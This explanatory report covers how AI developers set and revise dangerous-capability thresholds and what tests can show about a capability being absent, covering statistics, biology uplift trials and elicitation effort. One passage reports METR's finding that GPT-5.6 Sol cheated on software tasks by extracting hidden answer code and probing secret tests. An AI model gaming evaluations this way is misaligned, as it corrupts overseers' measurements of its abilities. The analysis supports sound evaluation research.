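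In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again, after someone raised the case where progress is steady or slowing overall but much faster than it would be without AI. For example, a chip shortage might cut the growth Anthropic would expect without AI to threefold a year, while AI keeps the actual figure at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two successive threefold increases, so progress would be twice as fast as without AI. This would satisfy the first condition in the April policy, even though progress had not sped up. Anthropic decided that such a case should not count, since the slowdown from other causes might keep offsetting AI's contribution.

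So the rate must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions over at least three model generations. In the chip-shortage example, if the fastest earlier rate was ninefold, growth would have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic also changed the second condition to require that further acceleration seem likely, not just possible. Both changes make the threshold harder to reach by this route. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones still) and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

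The threshold probably remains difficult to assess, because nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving without AI. The July wording partly avoids this by adding a rate from the past, but someone still has to decide when AI contributions became "significant", and squaring the baseline magnifies any mistake in it. Suppose that growth was ninefold a year before AI helped much and 27-fold afterwards. If an assessor counts the later period as free of significant AI contributions, the threshold rises from 81-fold to 729-fold, so the speedup AI has already caused makes it harder to show that AI is speeding up progress.

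### The stock-market filing of November 2026

Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. In an amended filing, which the press reported in early November, the company warned that its internal estimates suggested it might soon meet its own policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be past the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

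The filing is a borderline case. Under the policy, doubled progress counts if Anthropic observes *or expects* it. An assessor could argue that a company whose own estimates point to doubled progress soon already expects it, and so has met the first condition. Another could reply that "might soon" expresses a possibility, not an expectation. The policy sets no probability or time limit to settle this.

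According to UA.News, Anthropic also disclosed that it had not always noticed significant accelerations in its model development immediately and might not notice a future one in time. This is a serious weakness in a threshold that depends on the pace of progress. Testers can assess a model's biology skills before release, but a rate of progress only becomes clear over time, and by then the company may already have built the next model.

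Anthropic's incentives are also mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan and that it would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is both promising investors this development and warning them about it. This could lead the company to announce that it has reached the threshold early, to impress investors and protect itself legally, or late, to avoid the precautions the threshold triggers.

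### The novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons went through similar changes. In March 2025, the threshold was a model that could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. From February 2026, it was a model that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

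Anthropic rewrote this threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do everything from designing the agent to spreading it without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

The May wording is broader than the February wording in one respect and narrower in another. A model that lets a team without a specialist make a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would reach only the May threshold. A model that halves the time a leading specialist needs to design a far deadlier weapon, but is no help to a team without one, would arguably reach only the February threshold. It is hard to judge which model is more likely to come first, so it isn't clear whether the change made the threshold easier or harder to reach overall.

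The May wording is probably easier to test, though, because testers can compare how well a team does with the model to how well it would do with a specialist. That comparison is better defined than whether the model helps "significantly". Assessors could still disagree about a model that designs agents better than any specialist but is poor at working out why a batch has failed. Some might conclude that it has reached the threshold if the team can find the fault itself and complete the whole process, while others might conclude that it hasn't replaced the specialists if finding such faults is a large part of their job.

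### Baselines that move

A baseline tied to a year, such as OpenAI's 2021 or Anthropic's 2023, has the advantage that it does not change. Anthropic said in March 2025 that it chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much total risk the current generations of frontier models were creating.

The 2021 baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. Testers can stop the comparison group from using a chatbot, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and participants may have learned things from AI before the trial. If the comparison group benefits from any of this, it does better than a group from 2021 would have, and the trial understates how much the model helps.

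A company could compare its model with whatever is available now, which is easier, but then a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose five different companies release models one after another, and each model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the one before. The novice's chance has then risen by ten percentage points, even though none of the companies may consider its own two points significant.

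Google's framework leaves some room for this reasoning. In March 2025 Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act. The argument is reasonable for a single company deciding what to do next, but it changes the claim from "this model cannot help a novice make a weapon" to "this model cannot help a novice more than other models do". A model can satisfy the second claim and still be very dangerous.

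The assumed user can change in the same way. A programmer in 2026 who has spent two years asking chatbots about laboratory work may know much more biology than a programmer was expected to know when the threshold was written. If testers recruit such people as novices, they measure what the model adds to knowledge that the recruits have already gained from AI.

### The case for flexible wording

There are good reasons not to replace "significantly" with a number. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, had more exact rules, and in October 2024 the company reported how well it had followed them over the first year. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because its staff were improving the tests. It replaced the placeholder tasks in the policy with ones it thought were better, which on one reading broke the rules. In one domain, it did not design its tests to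 show the required sixfold safety margin, because its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence. In the first two cases, the company may well have learned more by not following the rules exactly. It then dropped several of its numerical rules, including some on how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities.

A precise threshold can also be set in the wrong place. Anthropic originally planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. By October 2024, according to its changelog, it had concluded that this ability, at the level first described, did not call for the stronger safeguards, so it kept the ability only as a prompt for further testing. A company bound to the original threshold would have spent its effort on the wrong danger. Tests fixed in advance may also miss risks that nobody had thought of when the tests were written,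 as Anthropic argued when it stopped using them.

Precise thresholds can also be gamed. If a threshold were a score of 70% on a particular biology test, a company whose model scored 68% would have a strong incentive to stop improving the prompts it uses in testing. It could also remove the topics on the test from the training data and leave equally dangerous ones in. An instruction to judge whether the model would really help a novice is harder to game, provided the person judging is honest and competent.

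That condition is the weak point. Because the deadline was exact, Anthropic reported that it was three days late, and outsiders could see the lapse. But nobody can show that a company has misapplied the word "significantly", so someone other than the developer needs to check how it applies a flexible threshold. Anthropic has moved in this direction by arranging for outside reviewers to assess the reasoning in its risk reports and publish any disagreements. The company selects the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of its investors, must approve them.

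A company could also keep the threshold in words and publish examples of what would count as reaching it. These would work a bit like legal precedents, where judges give "reasonable" a more definite meaning one case at a time. In March 2025 Anthropic planned something similar, which was to describe, where possible, the test results that would show a model was no longer safe under its existing protections. By February 2026 it had concluded that it could not say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold. It hopes to become more specific over time.

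### Learning, or moving the line?

Anthropic redefined its AI-research threshold three times between February and July 2026, as its models were getting closer to automating research. The timing alone doesn't show whether it was correcting flaws in the definition or moving the threshold to suit its models. People find the flaws in a definition by applying it to real cases, which they only have once models come close. But a company that wanted to move a threshold would also have no reason to do so until its models were near it.

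The direction of the changes is more informative. If Anthropic were only correcting mistakes, some revisions should make thresholds easier to reach and others harder, which is roughly what happened. The July change made the AI-research threshold harder to reach, and the May change made the novel-weapons threshold easier to reach in some ways and harder in others. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which Anthropic introduced in February, is easy to reach because it applies as soon as it is plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

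The most suspicious change is the removal of the threshold about entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had little to gain by avoiding the threshold, though. Crossing it would mainly have added a duty to explain how the company was dealing with the risk of models that pursue goals of their own, and Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. But the public lost a fairly concrete question, whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, and got the much more abstract one about rates of progress.

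Anthropic never promised to keep its thresholds unchanged. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post defending the February rewrite, notes that the company had always been able to revise its policy, although people easily got the impression that it had committed not to. The right to revise makes it more important to be able to tell good revisions from bad ones.

A company could provide much better evidence by applying both the old and the new wording to the same model and publishing both results. If the model is below both thresholds, the change made no difference to that model. If it is above the old threshold but below the new one, the change decided the outcome, and the company should have to justify the change on grounds other than the old threshold's inconvenience. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions of its framework, but the changelog does not report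 how its models would have fared under the old wording.

Settling the wording earlier would also help. Anthropic once committed to defining the tests for each level of protection by the time it had models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this commitment as needlessly complex, since dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be more practical, but the company is then likely to be reconsidering its thresholds when it has the most at stake in the answer.

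The November filing is some evidence that Anthropic didn't narrow the AI-research threshold in July to avoid reaching it. If it had, it probably wouldn't have told investors four months later that it might soon reach the threshold anyway. Anthropic may also have less reason to move the threshold now, since its current policy requires it to delay its work only in limited circumstances. But UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering further changes to the policy that would preserve human control over the development of frontier models. If Anthropic also rewrites the definition of dramatic acceleration, it could show whether its models had already reached the July version.

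## What can a test show about the absence of a capability?

When testers can't try a dangerous act, they use a safer substitute, called a proxy task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon by checking whether it helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. Concluding from the exam result that the model can't help build the weapon requires several further claims, and if any of them is false, the conclusion is unsupported.

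A few claims that a model lacks a capability need no tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text model, which cannot process audio because of how OpenAI built and trained it. But help with a weapon or a cyberattack takes the form of ordinary text and code, so developers cannot rule it out in the same way.

### From threshold to verdict

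*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the whole chain of argument for cyberattacks, in an outline of a safety case that a developer could fill in for its own model. It uses an inability argument because that is the simplest and best understood kind, and because developers were already relying on it, often without saying so.

The template starts from the claim that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It then separates conventional attacks from new kinds that AI might make possible. The tests cover only conventional attacks, because developers can't write tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. For new kinds, the inability argument relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread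 faster than the developer can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

For conventional attacks, the chain has five links.

In the threat model, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with $1,000 and several weeks to spend. This person wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure such as the power or water supply. The developer claims that the model can't raise the attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

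The developer has to test at least the easiest routes to serious harm, on the assumption that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This only works if the developer has found the easiest routes, but some attack methods are secret for national security reasons. It also assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models, which isn't guaranteed. A model might be bad at talking a help desk into resetting a password but good at searching a million lines of code for flaws.

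As a proxy for the real attack, testers use "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. One set of challenges covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. A computer can grade the answers by checking whether the model has retrieved the string.

The argument works only if a model that fails these challenges would also fail at the real attack. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains why this is hard to establish. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard set, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set, but real situations don't come from the set. A water company's control system may be harder to attack than any practice system, or much easier because nobody has updated it for ten years.

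To interpret a model's score, the developer needs a cut-off based on what an apprentice would score. The best way to set it is to give the challenges to non-experts and apprentices with only internet search to help them. But volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. If the apprentices make little effort, the cut-off will be too low, which errs on the side of caution. A lack of effort by non-experts working with the model has a different effect, making the model look less useful than it would be to someone determined. Developers also have an incentive to choose tasks that their model does badly on, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the selection.

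In a test, the model attempts tasks alone, with some human guidance, or as an assistant to people in an experiment. A low score is evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the test software works, the grading is correct, and the testers draw out as much from the model as an attacker could.

If the score is below the cut-off and everything above holds, the developer concludes that the model can't give the analyst an apprentice's abilities. The template treats a claim as true once there is evidence for it, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They also assume some claims without evidence, such as that they have identified every important reason a test might underestimate a model.

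### Confidence in the whole chain

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on this argument. They took a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to be true for the conclusion to follow. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they found that a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component:

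0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

If a developer is 95% confident in each of seven components of a safety case, its confidence in the conclusion is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, it would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, which Barrett and colleagues thought would be very hard to reach for claims that involve judgement. A full safety case has far more than seven components.

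The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent and that every component is necessary. A developer could do better with several separate arguments for the same claim. If it had two arguments, each 80% likely to be sound, and their weaknesses were unrelated, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was sound. But the weaknesses are often related, because the same staff run both sets of tests with the same software.

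The component figures are also judgements. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts to make the estimates reproducible, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of numerical confidence methods and one a positive view. The designers of the method that Barrett and colleagues used advise using its results to compare arguments, since the absolute values mean little. The 99.3% is therefore best taken as an illustration of how quickly small doubts add up.

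The doubts matter more the closer the model is to the cut-off. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, helped to write the template. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* endorses the approach for models with low enough capabilities, but warns that confidence should fall as results approach the thresholds. Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the challenges and that score is the cut-off. If a model solves 2%, the conclusion probably holds even if the tasks are somewhat unrealistic and the cut-off is somewhat wrong. If it solves 37%, either error could reverse the conclusion.

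*Safety Cases* (2024) similarly requires developers to show a large margin of safety, because better tools can make a model more capable after release. It rates the inability argument as potentially strong but predicts that it will stop working as AI improves, since a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The argument therefore works best for less capable models, which few people worry about.

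### The statistics of zero successes

Suppose that a model tries a task 60 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is q, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − q)⁶⁰. Statisticians find the highest rate still compatible with the result by asking which q would make this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the bound, which is 5% here.

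But users can try repeatedly, and at a success rate of 4.9%, 100 independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success. The table shows how many trials must all fail to rule out lower success rates.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
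| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that a user's total chance of success is below 5%, testers need about 58 trials with no successes for every attempt the user can make. Running that many trials may be feasible for automated hacking tasks that take minutes, but it is infeasible for laboratory work in which a single trial takes weeks.

When a model fails every trial of a task, its true success rate may be zero or just too low for the test to detect. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that something with a success rate of one in 200 has a 22% chance of failing 299 times in a row. A developer whose model fails all 299 trials can reasonably say that its success rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

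Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Her subject is how often models produce harmful outputs, but the mathematics also applies to capabilities. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public test. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, this result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. If the true rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies them by only about 1.3. A test of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

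Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test can provide more evidence than a larger one. If a team of skilled testers has methods that succeed 90% of the time on a dangerous model and 10% of the time on an acceptable one, a single failure cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. She calculates that, at a harm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence. The 90% figure is hard to verify. A team could estimate it by trying its methods on models it already knows to be dangerous, but a new model may need different methods.

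*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, turns these ideas into a formal procedure. It starts from the assumption that the model's success rate is at or above a chosen safety limit. The developer may call the capability absent only if the test results would be very unlikely under that assumption. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, so running too few trials leads to a result of "not shown" instead of "safe".

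Their procedure also works when the model sometimes succeeds, as is usual near a threshold. A model that solves 25 of 50 challenges has an upper bound of about 62% on its success rate. If the cut-off is 60%, the developer can't claim that the model is below it, even though its score is ten points lower.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test checks results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. When the capability is truly absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. It can't reduce the 2,995 trials in the table, though, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would have a more than 5% chance of showing no successes in any shorter run.

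Testing several capabilities at once raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten unrelated capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the developer will wrongly clear at least one capability about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten. Excluding a 1% success rate then takes 528 trials without a success for each capability, instead of 299.

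Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them. The models may still have lacked those capabilities, but the reports didn't show it.

### What independence assumes

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't make the result of another more or less likely. Tests of AI models often violate this assumption. If the 60 trials are ten runs at each of six tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task, ten runs of a task provide little more information than one. The testers then have about six independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 4.9% to 39%.

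A fault shared by all the trials can be even worse. If a mistake in the harness stops the model from running its own code, the model may fail all 60 trials for a reason unrelated to its abilities. Another thousand trials with the same harness would make the calculated upper bound on its success rate much lower without adding any evidence that it lacks the capability.

Users' attempts aren't always independent either, so the 99% in the table can be too high. A model might reliably break into one system in twenty and never into the others. If a well-defended bank is among the others, someone attacking only that bank gains nothing by trying a hundred times. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can try a hundred different ones, and then the 99% is about right.

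The trials must also resemble what users will do, which Kaur treats as a separate requirement from having enough of them. For trials that do, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the total probability of all the kinds of failure that haven't yet appeared in testing. It checks the bound by simulating 1,000 rounds of testing, each with 3,000 sessions drawn at random from a known collection of 4,961. Because the collection is known, the paper can calculate the true probability of an unseen failure and compare it with the bound.

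A company could learn a lot about its ordinary customers from a method like this, because it can sample their sessions. The method is much less useful against people who want a weapon. They are rare, look for whatever works, and learn from each failure, so a company can learn little about what they will try from a random sample of sessions.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code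 in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests were.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

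Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

How to score a model that cheats on a test depends on the capability in question. If the threshold concerns hacking, breaking into the grading software counts as a success. If it concerns AI research, a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown whether it can do the research, since it may have cheated on tasks that it could also have solved honestly. Counting cheating as failure therefore tends to underestimate the model's ability, which is the more dangerous error when the aim is to show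 that the ability is absent.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This inference is sensible, but it relies on OpenAI's own figures and on the model roughly following the trend. It would be least reliable for a model that was unexpectedly far above the trend, which is the kind of model that tests are most needed to detect.

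### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

In biology, quick tests can no longer settle whether a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests wasn't enough to argue strongly that the risk was high either, a situation Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity".

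Test results are ambiguous because the tasks are proxies for the capability. If a model can't answer written questions about growing a virus, it probably can't guide a novice through the work, so failing is useful evidence of inability. A model that answers them all may still be a poor guide, because the novice also needs steady hands, a sense of what healthy cells look like, and enough knowledge to notice when the model is wrong.

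A more direct test is to put people in a laboratory and see whether a model helps them. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind but described the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

The largest public trial comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks. Together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a common laboratory virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but no protocols and no teacher.

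Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI answers in search engines. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) managed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Taken alone, this suggests that the models were useless, but other results point to a modest benefit:

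- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group got there about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.
- When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it carries less weight than the main outcome.

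The trial is much better at ruling out very large effects than moderate ones. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and so few did that the trial lost most of its statistical power. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

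A test that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, though such results are often read as showing no difference. The University of Oxford describes equivalence testing, which separates negligible effects from inconclusive results. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data exclude an effect of that size. For the trial's main outcome, the 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. If a safety framework had set its limit at a tripling of that rate, the trial would have supported the claim that these models were below it, but with the limit at a doubling, the trial would have been inconclusive.

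The same counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. OpenAI and Anthropic set no numerical limit on uplift, so neither this trial nor a larger one can settle whether the models gave novices "meaningful" or "significant" help.

Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture to them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got much more help from the same models. But the trial was also easier than reality, since the participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. These differences have opposite effects on the estimate, and nobody knows which effect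 is larger.

A bigger trial would reduce the statistical uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. But the results of a bigger trial could still be out of date by the time they were published. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the 28th day of Hong and colleagues' trial, and they had to add it to the models that participants could use. When they published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, developers were already deciding whether to release models that none of the participants had used.

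## How much does the result depend on the effort put into elicitation?

The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, and nobody knows how they would have done with forty. Every capability test leaves a similar doubt, because the result depends on both the model and the effort testers put into helping it succeed.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Suppose that a model reaches a threshold if it can solve a share T of some set of tasks. Testers try various methods and keep their best result, s. Somebody with better methods might get a higher one, and C is the highest that anyone could get. Leaving luck aside,

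s ≤ C

More effort can raise s but can't lower it, since testers can discard any method that does worse than an earlier one. If s is at or above T, then so is C, and the model has reached the threshold. If s is below T, C could still be on either side. An inability claim requires C to be below T, so the developer has to estimate the elicitation gap, g = C − s, and show that

s + g < T

Testers can measure the capability they elicit from a model, but not how much they failed to elicit. They can only look at how much results have risen in the past when somebody tried harder, and the increases have often been large.

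### Prompts, tools and harnesses

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may fail a task because it refuses, misunderstands what the testers want or stops too early, and different instructions can fix any of these. Settings also matter, such as how long the model may reason before each step. OpenAI tests with its strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses, which removes the most obvious causes of failure, but testers can't try every possible prompt.

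Changing the harness can make a much bigger difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from cybersecurity. In one published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The first result was therefore not proof that the model was unable to exploit the rest.

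Testers who try several harnesses also have to decide which result counts. Suppose a score of 80% on a set of tasks indicates a dangerous ability, and a model scores 60% with a standard harness and 95% with one designed for that model. The two harnesses then lead to opposite conclusions. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, since the standard harness gives them all the same help. But the higher score is the relevant one for a claim that the model lacks the ability, because a determined user will choose whichever harness works best.

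### Attempts and computing time

Testers also decide how many attempts to allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, in medicine, how good the answer was). In the other half, it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks. Feedback helped most on one set of expert questions and one set of software tasks, where the models could use it to guide their search.

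A test without feedback may underestimate how much a model can help a hacker, though it is probably realistic for slower work such as growing a virus.

Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most with questions the models answered without tools, and least with tasks where the models worked in a computer environment and each step built on earlier ones.

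Some of the largest recent gains have come from letting models work for longer. Testers usually limit how long a model works by capping its tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect on hacking tasks in *More compute, more capability*. AISI found that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best current models have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they have the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours.

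AISI also found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

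A model can also get stuck before it reaches the part of a test that matters. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens to attack Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The model failed, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. McFadyen and colleagues report that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both Cooling Tower and a second simulation.

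Long runs cost little compared with what many attackers could spend. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes experiments with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. The attacker in Goemans and colleagues' safety case, a data analyst with $1,000, could pay for about a hundred such runs.

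In these experiments, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would reach 60% at about 2.4 billion tokens. The trend might stop well before that, but a developer could not tell from tests that only went up to 50 million tokens.

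The gap has also grown as models have improved. AISI reports that many earlier models stopped making progress early in a run, so a larger budget rarely changed the result, but this started to change with models released around November 2025. For models released over the past year, the trend in the length of hacking tasks they can do is about 60% steeper when AISI measures it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A company that keeps its test budget constant will probably underestimate each new model's abilities by more than the last.

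A larger token budget doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI also cites METR's results as a sign that some software tasks may not benefit from very large budgets. AISI finds that models gain most when they can check their own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. In biology, the gap may therefore depend more on how skilfully people use the model than on how many tokens it gets.

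### Further training and later inventions

Users who can train a model further may get much more out of it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues compared further training with other ways of improving a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and harnesses. For each technique, they used published results to estimate how much more computing power the developer would have needed in the original training to get the same benefit. The estimated increase was more than fivefold for most techniques and more than twentyfold for some. Where a technique involved further training, it typically took less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

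Those estimates come from obsolete models and combine results from experiments with different designs. AISI's measurements are more direct because AISI tested the same model at several budgets. The results also suggest that attackers now need less skill to get large gains. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that work on many kinds of task, so a specialist who designed a harness for one kind of attack could presumably do better.

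Some elicitation methods are developed only after a developer has tested its model, so the developer can account for them only by testing again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to reassess a model comprehensively after a fourfold increase in effective training compute or six months' worth of improvements made after training. OpenAI promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed". Its framework also applies again if the earlier reports on an existing model no longer fit because OpenAI has changed how people can use it, for example by letting customers train it further.

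### From 1% of compute to "appropriate" effort

Of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025, seven address elicitation. Anthropic's original 2023 policy was unusually specific. It set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, so if a model had taken $200 million of computing power to train, testers would have used about $2 million more to draw out its abilities. As a safety buffer, the policy also required the tested model to be far enough below a threshold that six times as much effective compute would not bring it there.

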